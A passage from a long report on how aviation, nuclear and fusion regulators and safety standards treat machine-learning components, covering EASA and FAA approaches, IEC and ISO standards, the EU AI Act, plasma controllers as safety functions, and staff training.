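| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI, for systems that assist or cooperate with people | Consultation ran from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026; EASA still preparing its responses on 10 September |
| Second proposal | Applies the general specifications to each area of aviation | Planned for 2026; not published by 10 September |
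| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Development and assurance of aviation systems that use machine learning | Draft; publication target 31 December 2026 |

The first proposal does not offer a complete route to approval, because EASA still has to connect the proposal's general framework to the rules for aircraft, crews, air traffic control and other areas. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the second proposal would do this in 2026, but in September of that year *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described it as forthcoming. The delay is understandable, since EASA's terms of reference for the task list regulations on subjects as different as air traffic controllers' licences, drone airspace,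 aerodromes and information security.

EASA (2026) calls Proposed Issue 03 the last concept paper foreseen in its current AI roadmap. The draft's inclusion of reinforcement learning matters for controllers like those tested on the TCV and DIII-D tokamaks, which learned by trial and error and would have fallen outside the earlier guidance. But the draft comes before the rules and only explores what EASA might expect, so developers cannot use it as a rule.

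EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, and SAE International are writing a standard together, with authorities taking part. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to models trained on labelled examples, frozen before use, and no higher than level C. It excludes information security and human factors. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives the end of December as the publication date, and mid-2027 for a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

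### The FAA and the cruise-level network

Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's approach top-down, because EASA writes guidance before approving applications, and the FAA's bottom-up, because the FAA learns from individual projects. The FAA expects applicants to use existing safety processes wherever they work. Where a project needs something new, the FAA and the applicant settle the matter in an issue paper, which records how that applicant will show compliance. The FAA's 2024 roadmap also separates "learned" systems, which are frozen before use, from "learning" systems, which change in service, and starts with learned systems.

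An early case is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests altitudes to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of a program that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function partly because the stakes were low, since the pilot always decides and the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards.

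This is the most concrete milestone in the public record, but its scope is narrow. The FAA accepted a way of showing that the network complies, which is not yet approval of a product that contains it. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say the project demonstrates that such algorithms "can be certified under existing processes", but it supports that claim only for a small advisory network whose errors have minor effects. It provides little guidance for a network that flies the aircraft.

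EASA has its own case-by-case route through special conditions, which are extra requirements for one product. According to its AI roadmap, EASA already uses them to apply its first two concept papers to certification projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 summary of its work lists guidance, research and a rule proposal, but no approved product.

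The two authorities' approaches are therefore more alike than the labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" suggest. Both handle early projects individually, prefer frozen models, begin with less critical functions and take part in the committee writing the joint standard. The FAA gives industry less advance guidance because each issue paper settles only one applicant's case. EASA gives more, but risks writing detailed objectives before anyone has much experience of meeting them. A manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June that the two agencies' leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation.

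### Safety integrity levels and the standards for AI

Outside aviation, many engineers start from IEC 61508 and its safety integrity levels (SILs). A network's measured performance does not establish its level on its own, even when it falls within the range for that level. For example, the instability warning described earlier may miss 5 percent of instabilities, so it cuts the number of unmitigated ones by a factor of 20, which is within the range of 10 to 100 for SIL 1.

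The claim fails because IEC 61508 uses those factors only for functions needed no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, it limits dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵, or about one in 11 years of continuous operation. With 100 instabilities a year, the network would miss five, which is 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour even when averaged over every hour of the year.

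The second reason, which would hold even if the network were much better, is that the hourly figure is meant for random hardware failures. For systematic faults, the standard prescribes development techniques that become stricter with each level. A network's errors are systematic, and techniques such as code review and coverage testing can't find them. The standard does advise against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but that advice covers only this one technique, not neural networks in general.

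ISO/IEC TR 5469, whose usage levels from A1 to D appeared in the hydrogen example, addresses the gap by adding three classes of technology. Class I covers AI that developers can fully assess with existing functional safety standards. In Class II the existing standards aren't enough, but developers can identify other methods that supply the missing evidence. In Class III no such methods are known. A network that triggers disruption mitigation automatically would be at usage level A1, the most demanding, and its developers would have to argue that it belongs in Class II. A small linear model might qualify for Class I. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements. ISO and IEC designed its successor, the three-part technical specification TS 22440, to add them, along with guidance and worked examples.

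ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, does a similar job for road vehicles. It builds on the car industry's standards for malfunctions and for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough, such as when a camera can't recognise a pedestrian in fog. It covers the AI component's safety requirements and data, the assurance argument, and monitoring after release, so it overlaps considerably with AMLAS.

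ISO/IEC 24029 covers only the robustness of neural networks. Its first part surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and its second explains how to use formal methods. The standard helps an engineer state precisely which disturbances a network should withstand, but the engineer still has to identify those disturbances from the hazard analysis.

Classification societies and inspection companies have begun to publish their own guidance. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) lists much the same documents that EASA asks for, covering the system's operation, human oversight, data quality, validation and monitoring in service. A plant owner could include such a list in a contract long before any law requires it.

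### What binds a developer

These documents differ greatly in legal force.

| Kind | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Law | EU AI Act; the EU's basic aviation regulation | The developer must comply |
| Conditions for one project | EASA special conditions | Bind the applicant for that product |
| Accepted means of compliance | The FAA's agreement with Collins; DO-178C for aviation software | A recognised way to comply; an applicant may propose another |
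| Standards | IEC 61508; ISO/PAS 8800; ED-324 once published | Voluntary unless a law, authority or contract calls for them |
| Advice | EASA's concept papers; ISO/IEC TR 5469; Bureau Veritas's guidelines | No force of its own |

A document can move up the table if regulators recognise or adopt it. An industry committee wrote DO-178C, and the standard carries weight in certification because both authorities recognise it. Bezzecchi and colleagues hope that ED-324 will gain the same recognition. NPA 2025-07 has no legal effect until EASA adopts it.

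The AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Such a component is high-risk if it belongs to a product that is covered by listed EU product laws and needs an outside assessment before sale. The Act also lists particular uses as high-risk, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data (Article 10), record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

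The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, so a learned controller on a research tokamak could plausibly be exempt. A commercial fusion plant could not rely on this exemption, so its controller could fall under the Act, as could that of any other electricity supplier.

The Act treats aviation separately. Article 108 amends the basic aviation regulation so that EU bodies must take the high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. On its page for NPA 2025-07, EASA presents the proposed specifications as its response. A manufacturer would then mostly deal with one set of aviation rules instead of proving compliance twice.

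The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations start at different times. The original text applied the high-risk rules to the named uses from 2 August 2026 and to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to amend both the Act and the basic aviation regulation. The proposal linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of supporting standards, with final deadlines of 2 December 2027 for the named uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Many published guides still give the original dates, so the current consolidated law is the better source for developers' deadlines.

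### Good process or demonstrated performance

The FAA's main objection to ED-324 is that the draft focuses mostly on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deploy. In meetings with industry, the agency has described what it wants to measure instead. For the altitude network, the measures would include how closely its recommendations match the correct ones, the expected error on new flights, and the confidence in that estimate. They would also include how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, whether the data cover every valid input, and what the network does with inputs outside its domain.

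Le and Cao's ten networks differed widely in provable robustness, although only the random seed had changed. This supports the FAA's position, because an auditor who examined only the process would have given all ten the same mark.

The committee argues in its defence that requirements and objectives control errors that a final test may not reveal. This argument is also convincing, as the late labels in the plasma example showed. The committee describes its draft as performance-based because it sets thresholds that the model must meet, and EASA asks for tests of the frozen model. The disagreement is about how much each kind of evidence should count.

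The answer should probably depend on the assurance level, because lower failure rates take more flying to demonstrate. The table applies the earlier 3/*T* rule to the usual limits for each level, assuming a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Level | Usual limit on failures per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
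| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

At level C, a manufacturer could run a network in shadow mode for a year and obtain direct evidence of its failure rate, provided someone can recognise each failure and the network does not change. This is not feasible at level A, so certification has to rely on design, proof and a disciplined process. For conventional software, decades of experience suggest that the process works. Nobody has comparable experience with learning assurance, so it is reasonable for EASA and the standards committee to stop at level C for now.

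According to mefby, EASA's latest draft would also let a system that makes flying safer overall earn a reduction of one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set minimum. The argument in favour is that certification has traditionally counted the accidents a system might cause and ignored those it might prevent, which can keep a useful warning system out of the cockpit. However, the applicant would have to estimate the benefit before the system enters service, from the same kind of limited data that made its failure rate uncertain. Shadow operation could supply some of that evidence, but it can't show how pilots will behave once they rely on the system.

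## How nuclear and fusion regulators treat learned components

Nuclear regulators, like aviation authorities, ask for more evidence about functions whose failure could do more harm. An aircraft has to keep flying when a part fails, but a nuclear plant can usually shut down, so regulators expect separate systems that can stop the plant and keep it safe whatever its ordinary controls do. A plant may therefore be able to use a learned component that nobody can show to be reliable, as long as other systems protect people when it fails.

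### Functions sorted by importance to safety

Engineers who follow the international standard IEC 61226 sort a nuclear plant's safety functions into three categories. Category A functions, such as inserting the control rods to stop a reactor, have the main role in preventing an accident from harming people. Category B functions support Category A functions, for example by keeping the reactor away from conditions that would require inserting the rods. Category C functions, such as some alarms, have a smaller or less direct role. IEC 60880 applies to software for Category A functions, and IEC 62138 applies to software for Categories B and C.

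Regulators also expect defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, each able to stop an accident if the others fail. The layers have to be independent, so that one fault can't disable two of them. Engineers separate the layers physically and use different designs to guard against common-cause failures.

Canada's nuclear regulator (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out joint principles for AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The document sorts uses by how significant a failure would be and by how autonomous the AI is, which largely determines whether people have time to check its output.

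| | People can check the output first | People have little or no time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little effect on safety | More freedom to deploy | The operator has to maintain the model and control changes to it |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Thorough verification of outputs, as when AI helps to design a safety system | The AI has to work, or sturdier systems have to limit the harm, as with control and protection algorithms |

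A plasma controller that acts every few milliseconds belongs in the right-hand column. Its row depends on the rest of the plant.

### Safety from the surrounding system

CNSC, ONR and NRC state that nobody yet has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail as part of a larger system, and that testing alone can't give any significant assurance of safety for most AI systems. The claim about testing is too strong as a general rule. If a disruption predictor catches 299 disruptions without a miss, that supports a miss rate below 1 percent as long as conditions stay the same. But the claim seems right for Category A functions, which usually need a much lower failure rate and whose worst cases are too rare to test on in such numbers.

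They suggest getting the reliability from the design of the whole system instead. They advise using the simplest suitable technology and using conventional equipment to limit what the AI can receive and send. If every output that the equipment lets through is safe, a wrong output can't cause an accident.

The consultancy Adelard developed this approach in a report for ONR. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) describes three claims that a safety case could make:

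- The plant can tolerate any failure of the AI.
- A failure could be dangerous, but other equipment or people would prevent the harm.
- The AI may cause some harm, but it prevents more serious harm.

The last claim is the hardest to support because it requires an estimate of how often the AI fails. The first claim requires identifying every output the AI could produce, which is feasible for a network that adjusts one valve within fixed stops but not for one that plans long sequences of actions.

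British law also requires operators to reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable. Keeping the network's output within safe limits is therefore not enough. Adelard points out that a random number generator could work within the same limits. The operator has to show that the network is preferable to a conventional component. Most of the tokamak experiments described earlier would help little here, because few of them compared the network with a conventional controller on the same task.

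Tighter limits on the output make the system easier to monitor but reduce what the plant gains from using AI. Adelard also warns against relying heavily on monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs.

### Mock safety cases for welds and waste

ONR has tested these arguments in regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone applies for permission. ONR's *End of project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023) describes the first trial, which covered a robotic glovebox (a sealed box for handling hazardous material) and the use of AI to support or challenge claims about structural integrity. A second trial ran from September 2025 to March 2026. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), participants drafted parts of mock safety cases around the claims that the system's requirements are well enough defined, that the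 system meets them at first, and that it will keep meeting them.

One proposed system inspects radiographs of welds, where a missed defect could lead to a leak of radioactive material. One network clears a radiograph or reports a defect, and a second judges whether the defect needs action. A human radiographer checks only a sample of the decisions. The target is to detect 90 percent of serious defects, with 95 percent confidence. Detecting 29 out of 29 serious defects would be enough, because a network that detected only 90 percent of them would find all 29 less than one time in 20.

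However, the developers trained and tested the networks only on images that contain defects, so the test can't measure how often the system would report a defect in a sound weld. A network that reported a defect in every image would meet the target but save the radiographers no work.

Another system uses a neural network to pick out particular items of nuclear waste so that they go to the right store. The network currently detects about 80 percent of them, whereas careful manual inspection combined with gamma-ray measurements has produced no misplaced items. The new design keeps a conventional gamma detector, which is a different technology from the network, as defence in depth requires. However, ONR describes the detector as checking the items that the network has identified. If it checks only those, it would catch a wrongly chosen item but not an overlooked one, which is the network's most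 important error.

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed systems would be incompatible with British regulation. It states that the report isn't a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application. The report also summarises ONR-commissioned research, which found no suitable way to assure an AI system whose failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that AI could be used widely in the industry in combination with other technologies.

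### Advice, guidance and binding rules

None of these documents creates a legal duty. CNSC, ONR and NRC say their principles are neither requirements nor guidance, and warn that one regulator's acceptance of a system doesn't commit the others. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to AI in nuclear power (IAEA, 2025) presents experts' opinions rather than a consensus of the agency's member states. In it, the agency asks plant owners to explain why they need AI and why it is better than other technologies. The guide leaves safety and security to a separate publication, which ONR said in April 2026 was still in preparation.

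In the United States, the Southwest Research Institute examined the NRC's regulations and more than 500 of its regulatory guides. The resulting gap assessment appeared in October 2024. NRC summarises the existing framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that may need more guidance. (The agency's web pages now call AI "super intelligence", which NRC explains as a change of name for the same technologies after an executive order.)

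*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), by an NRC data scientist, describes an assessment that found possible gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. For example, some guides imply that a person will carry out an action, and some start-up test programmes may leave out AI. The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, tests that cover rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of computations and predictions.

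An NRC working group then compared nine ways to respond. It preferred guidance suited to each use and ranked new regulations, reliance on general AI standards, and no change among the least desirable. Dennis notes that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily judge whether an application is complete. According to Grosvenor and colleagues' account of the gap assessment, physics-based models are also expected in roles that matter for safety.

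Nuclear law and licence conditions apply to a neural network as they do to any other equipment, but operators have no agreed way to show compliance. IEC's *Nuclear facilities instrumentation and control and electrical power systems artificial intelligence applications* only proposes a structure for future nuclear AI standards and a working group to write them. The *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* describes all current use of AI at nuclear power plants as unrelated to safety functions. Participants in an international project have since written a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

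### The hazards of a fusion plant

Regulators wrote most of this advice with fission reactors in mind. A fission reactor contains enough fuel for months or years, and its chain reaction can speed up if controls fail. Even after shutdown, radioactive decay produces enough heat to melt the core unless cooling continues. A fusion plasma contains only enough fuel for seconds and has no chain reaction. A severe disturbance cools the plasma and stops the fusion.

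The main radioactive hazards of fusion are tritium and activated material. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that many designs use as fuel. It can pass through hot metal and can enter the body as water. Activated material is steel, dust or other matter that neutrons from the plasma have made radioactive. It gives off some heat after shutdown, though far less than the core of a fission reactor.

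A fusion machine also stores a great deal of energy. ITER's magnets hold 41 gigajoules, equal to about ten tonnes of TNT. This energy matters for the public mainly because it could help radioactive material escape. For example, a beam of fast electrons from a disruption might puncture a cooling pipe inside the vessel. Water would flash into steam and raise the pressure, and if the vessel or its seals then failed, tritium and radioactive dust could get out. A plasma controller can affect public safety through a chain of events like this.

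### Fusion licensing in the United States, Britain and France

On 26 February 2026, the NRC proposed its first rule written specifically for fusion, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says the rule would treat fusion machines as a kind of particle accelerator, in line with the 2024 ADVANCE Act. Developers would need a licence under Part 30 of the NRC's regulations, which covers radioactive by-products, instead of a reactor licence. Orrick's *NRC Proposed Fusion Rule Further Clarifies Path for Commercial Deployment* (2026) adds that applications would focus on tritium and activated material, and that the NRC has drafted detailed guidance to go with the rule.

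NRC's *Rulemaking Status* page gave 27 May 2026 as the deadline for comments. The proposal is not binding until the NRC issues a final rule, so developers need to check whether it has. Developers are still regulated in the meantime. Many American states license radioactive materials under agreements with the NRC, and Foley's *From Patchwork to Framework* notes that some of them already license fusion machines and would continue to do so.

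In Britain, the Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion energy plants from the nuclear site licence that fission plants need, so ONR wouldn't license them. In England, the Environment Agency regulates their radioactive material and waste, and the Health and Safety Executive regulates the safety of workers and the public. Both regulators took part in ONR's second AI trial, so its lessons may well influence how they examine a learned plasma controller.

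France takes a stricter approach to ITER. It classes the machine as a basic nuclear installation, the same legal category as a fission power station, and authorised its construction by decree in 2012. The regulator, now called ASNR, supervises it. ITER has to identify the components that are important for protecting people and the environment, and show that each will work in the conditions assumed in the safety analysis.

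The lighter American and British regimes suit fusion machines, which can't melt down. They may also give less attention to control software, especially in the United States, where the proposed application centres on radioactive material. An American reviewer would probably examine a plasma controller closely only if its failure could contribute to a release, so the developer's own classification of the controller is very important.

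### One plasma controller in three roles

Suppose a future power plant burns tritium and uses a neural network to hold the plasma's shape and position. Engineers have to classify the network by what the plant's safety analysis assumes about it. A safety function is credited if the analysis relies on it to keep harm to people within permitted limits.

| Role of the network | Assumption in the safety analysis | What happens if the network fails |
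|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | The network can fail at any moment | The plasma disrupts, and a separate system limits the damage |
| Machine protection, such as triggering disruption mitigation | Mitigation may fail, and the vessel still contains the tritium | The plant may need months of repairs, but no significant release follows |
| Credited safety function | The network acts correctly and in time | Tritium or radioactive dust may escape |

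The same trained network could appear in any of these rows. In the first, the owner mainly needs evidence that the network controls the plasma well. In the second, the owner and insurers need a miss rate low enough to protect their investment. In the third, the regulator needs evidence, and for a demanding function nobody yet knows how to provide it.

A separate protection system can keep the network in the first row. For example, pressure sensors could detect a coolant leak, and simple hard-wired logic could then end the plasma. The sensors, power supply and command path would have to be separate from the network's, and the network must not be able to block the command. Engineers would also have to consider the worst commands the network could send, such as full voltage on the coils that push the plasma towards the wall. If the protection system still works under those commands, engineers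 don't need to explain in the safety case how the network computes its commands.

A network can also become a credited function without anyone intending it. As an illustration, suppose engineers have shown that the vessel can withstand 3,000 severe disruptions, and the plant will run 10,000 pulses a year for 20 years. The vessel will last if no more than 1.5 percent of those 200,000 pulses disrupt. If the safety analysis assumes a lower rate because the network controls the plasma well, it relies on the network. The plant could instead count disruptions with conventional instruments and stop operating before the total reaches 3,000. The count would protect people even if the network performed badly, although the owner might lose years of production.

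Performing well as an ordinary controller wouldn't qualify a network for a more critical role. Participants in ONR's trial concluded that moving an AI system to a different use requires a new assessment. Years of routine pulses might include no coolant leaks, so they would provide little evidence of how well the network recognises one.

No public record shows that any regulator has certified or accepted a learned component as a credited safety function in a fusion machine. The tests of learned controllers on TCV, DIII-D and other tokamaks were research experiments, and success in them is not regulatory approval.

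### IEC 61511 and neural networks

A fusion plant also has hazards found in chemical plants, such as pressurised water, very cold liquids and flammable hydrogen. For these, engineers may use IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. It covers safety instrumented systems, which use sensors, logic and devices such as valves to bring a process to a safe state.

Fink and colleagues report that the current standard doesn't consider neural networks for these systems. It doesn't ban them, but it gives developers no list of accepted techniques to follow. A developer would have to build an argument from other documents, such as ISO/IEC TR 5469, and persuade an assessor to accept it. For most plants, using conventional logic for the safety function and keeping any neural network outside it will be much easier to justify.

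Under IEC 61511, designers may not assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous situations less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour unless the system itself meets the standard. To support even that rate by testing, a learned controller would have to run on one plant for about 34 years without a failure. Until it has done so, designers should assume that it fails much more often and check that the protection can handle the higher rate.

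### Extra demands on the protection system

The controller's quality still affects safety when the protection system is separate. Each time the controller fails to keep the plasma within a limit, it places a demand on the protection system. The accident rate is roughly the number of demands per year multiplied by the probability that protection fails on each demand.

If a protection system fails once in 1,000 demands and a conventional controller causes one demand a year, an accident follows about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller runs the plasma closer to its limits and causes 20 demands a year, the interval falls to about 50 years with the same protection system. Restoring the original interval would require a protection system that fails only once in 20,000 demands.

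CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI system at a fission plant that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The system has no direct connection to the reactor, but the turbine begins to trip more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. An engineer who looked only at the AI system's outputs might classify the system as harmless.

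A good learned controller could instead reduce the demands on protection. On the EXL-50U tokamak, loss of vertical control caused most disruptions, and a network that prevented them would have this effect. The plant would be safer, but the safety case could include the improvement only by relying on the network, which would make it a credited function. Any extra demands the network causes have to be counted either way. Leaving out the improvement seems a reasonable way to keep the network out of the safety argument, since any resulting error in the estimate is on the safe side.

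The owner should therefore set a limit on protection trips before the network enters service. If the safety case allows two a year and the network causes three by June, staff should return to the conventional controller and find out why. Staff can count trips without understanding how the network works, and a rising count may be the first sign that the plasma has moved away from the conditions in the training data.

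### Dependence on learned control

The separation can also weaken gradually as the plant changes around the network. Suppose the network holds the plasma at a pressure that no conventional controller can manage. The owner sells the extra electricity, and designers of later plants leave thinner margins because they expect the same performance. Staff can then no longer switch off the network without causing a disruption, even though the safety case may still describe it as ordinary control.

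Adelard thinks a conventional system probably couldn't take over what an AI component does, and expects a person to take control instead. In a tokamak, no person could take over in time. But a simpler conventional fallback, as in the Simplex design, would be enough if it could bring the plasma down safely from every state in which operators allow the network to run. If it can't do this from the highest pressures, operators should either avoid those pressures or accept a disruption each time the network fails there, and count those disruptions in the plant's demand rate.

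People can also become dependent on AI, and participants in ONR's trial were concerned that this could erode staff skills, particularly where people have to step in when the AI is unavailable. A control-room team that has never run a pulse without the network may not know which warning signs to look for.

ONR also suggests that operators start with strict controls and relax some of them as experience shows they are unnecessary. This is sensible for controls that only slow down the work. But when a tokamak operator widens a permitted range because the network has never produced a bad output, the plant relies on the network a little more. Engineers should review the network's classification with any such change.

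During commissioning, staff could deliberately switch the network off at low plasma current to check that the conventional controller ends the pulse safely. They could repeat the test at each higher current and after every retraining or major upgrade. If the owner ever refuses to allow the test because it would be too dangerous, the network has become a safety function, even if the safety case doesn't classify it as one.

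## What scientists and engineers should be taught

A network can become a safety function without anyone deciding that it should, and the plant then relies on its staff to notice. In the plasma example, other faults also arose because people who may have been good at their own work lacked knowledge from outside it. A technician replaced a coil without knowing that a network depended on it, and a programmer marked the point of no return without knowing how much warning the beam needed. Courses for such people should therefore start from what each of them has to do and how an examiner could check that they can do it.

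### What safety standards already require

IEC 61508 requires people who work on a safety system to be competent for their specific duties. According to British guidance hosted by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, a committee draft of the standard changed staff competence from a recommendation to a requirement. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* stress that not everyone has to be an expert in functional safety. For example, someone who installs a pressure transmitter has to be able to install it properly. According to Primatech's *Process Safety Competence and the IEC 61511 Standard*, IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, also requires departments and organisations to be competent for the activities they are accountable for.

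*SC40* (2023) is a safety code of the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which runs large British research facilities, including accelerators. It sets separate requirements for people who own, design, maintain or operate a safety system. All of them must train at least every five years and demonstrate competence on the particular system they work on. The code prefers courses accredited by a certification body for everyone except operators. Operators must know, for example, what to do when an alarm sounds, whom to call and how to report a fault, and they must train again after a major change or a long shutdown.

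The code's training topics cover risk reduction, safety functions and integrity levels, but not training data or learned models. An engineer could complete an accredited course without ever hearing of data leakage. A laboratory could close part of this gap by treating a retrained network as a major change.

Reviewers need other abilities. The *Competency framework for independent safety assessors* from the IET, a British engineering institution, requires skill in auditing and independent analysis, knowledge of the technology and the law, and the character to stay independent.

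### Proposals for a curriculum

The National Academies committee calls for graduate courses that combine machine-learning design, information technology, systems safety and security, and cooperation between people and machines. It also wants computer science departments to teach safety engineering, employers to retrain their current staff, and regulators to learn enough to be a "smart customer". The fields are sensible, but the committee doesn't say what graduates should be able to do.

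In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Competencies in Engineering Education*, Schleiss (2025) derived 33 statements of competence from nine publications and interviews with 11 industry practitioners, then asked 32 experts to rate each for relevance and clarity. After the ratings, Schleiss dropped seven statements and added one, leaving 27. The experts gave their highest relevance scores, 3.72 out of 4, to identifying real problems that suit AI and to working in multidisciplinary teams.

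None of the 27 statements mentions hazards, safety requirements or safety cases. The closest are about communicating the risks of adopting AI and assessing its wider implications. The choice of experts may partly explain this, since almost half worked in computing or software and none in aerospace or nuclear engineering. Schleiss dropped a statement about integrating AI components into existing IT systems, which 24 experts had supported, one short of the usual cut-off. For a plasma network, rounding errors and missed deadlines appear during integration, so a fusion laboratory should put that statement back.

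Several experts said that the competencies people need depend on their role. One pointed out that most engineers will never build a model, but almost all will implicitly evaluate one by using it. Schleiss suggests defining competencies by role, as medical schools do.

Razdan, Malayjerdi and colleagues' *SafeAV curriculum* is mainly about safety. Universities and companies in Estonia, Latvia, Poland and the Czech Republic wrote it for courses on autonomous vehicles. It has six bachelor's modules and six master's modules, each taking 25 to 30 hours. Master's students calibrate sensors, design test scenarios, apply formal verification tools and write safety assurance documents. They must present documented practical work to pass, but the curriculum doesn't define the standard that work must meet.

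One master's module covers simulation, model checking, reachability, nonlinear control and several standards. In 30 hours, students could learn to read a proof but probably not to write one for a new machine. *The Significance of Symbolic Logic for Scientific Education* describes a full undergraduate course (2024) in which students learn to prove safety properties of computer-controlled physical systems. The course has more than 20 hours of recorded lectures alone, and very few of its students start with a background in both engineering and formal methods.

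The SafeAV project has no results yet. TalTech's *Harmonizations of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation and Verification for Higher Education* gives 2027 as the release date for the handbook and laboratory guide, and reports that three universities have begun piloting the project's AI tools for students and teachers.

Existing software degrees leave gaps too. Kahani and Jaskolka (2026), in *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers*, compared the required courses at five universities with a list of topics and surveyed instructors. The instructors strongly supported teaching model monitoring, version control for models, and data requirements, but few of the courses covered them. Actual coverage may be somewhat higher, because Kahani and Jaskolka counted a topic only if the published course material named it.

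Fusion laboratories fill some gaps with short schools. MIT PSFC's *PSFC hosts the 6th Computational Physics School for Fusion Research* explains that MIT's school began in 2019 because plasma physicists and nuclear engineers often had little formal training in machine learning and high-performance computing. In summer 2026 it had more than 25 students, and a new companion school on disruptions had 20, according to Columbia Fusion Research Center's *Columbia Fusion Researchers Lecture at Fusion Summer Schools* (2026). William & Mary's *AI/ML for Fusion Summer School 2026* (2026) offered undergraduates two weeks of teaching. MiRACL's *Summer School 2026* lists the disruption school's topics as disruptions themselves, research on predicting and mitigating them, and modelling tools. Students who learned all of this would still need to be taught how to derive a requirement from a hazard.

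### Tasks for each role

The table lists tasks for five roles, starting with the domain scientist, such as a plasma physicist. "Inferred" means the task follows from a failure or method described earlier, not from a published recommendation.

| Role | Task | Sign of competence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain scientist | Decide whether the problem needs a learned model | Names a conventional method and what the network must do better | Schleiss for choosing suitable problems; the comparison is inferred |
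| Domain scientist | Turn a hazard into physical limits | Accounts for every millisecond of the warning time | Inferred |
| Domain scientist | Check the labels | Relabels a sample with another instrument and reports the disagreement | Inferred |
| Machine-learning developer | Find leakage | Splits data by pulse, removes inputs unavailable in real time and reports the new miss rate | Inferred |
| Machine-learning developer | Test the data and the model's robustness | Shows where data are thin; repeats tests with noise and missing sensors | *SafeAV curriculum*; missing sensors inferred |
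| Machine-learning developer | Version and monitor the deployed model | Rebuilds it from records; names who responds when its inputs drift | Kahani and Jaskolka for the topics; the test is inferred |
| Safety engineer | Write a hazard-linked requirement | States the event, response, deadline and tolerable failure rate | STFC for safety functions; use for networks is inferred |
| Safety engineer | Read a verification result | States which inputs, plant model and time span a proof covers, and a danger it leaves out | *SafeAV curriculum* for the limits of tools; the test is inferred |
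| Safety engineer | Set a fallback | Finds the last recoverable state and switches before it | Inferred |
| Operator | Respond to alarms and report faults | Does both correctly in a drill on the actual machine | STFC; the drill is inferred |
| Operator | Return control to the conventional controller | Practises at low current after every retraining | Inferred |
| Reviewer | Challenge the safety case | Repeats an analysis independently and documents the findings | IET |

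Some tasks, such as CERN's shared work on specifications, need several people. In a small laboratory, one person may have to fill two roles, but nobody should review a network they developed.

### An exercise with a flawed predictor

Suppose students receive 500 recorded tokamak pulses, 100 of them unstable, and the code of a network that predicts instabilities. The examiner has planted six faults. The developers want permission for the network to reduce the heating power automatically whenever it predicts an instability. To meet the requirement, the network must give a timely warning in at least 95 percent of unstable pulses. The students have a week to rerun whatever they like, and then each must sign a decision on whether to grant permission. The numbers here are illustrative.

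| Developers' statement | What students should find |
|---|---|
| The network gets 99.6 percent of its risk scores right | A network that never gives a warning would get 99.2 percent right |
| It passed a test on separate data | The developers shuffled short slices, so the same pulses appear in training and testing |
| It uses eight standard signals | One is a plasma shape that the laboratory calculates only after the pulse |
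| The training data cover normal operation | Heating never exceeded 5 megawatts in the archive, but the request covers up to 8 |
| A proof shows that it is robust | The proof covers sensor errors of up to 2 percent around 20 recorded instabilities |
| Power limits and an operator prevent harm | The limits ignore the state of the plasma, and the operator is too slow |

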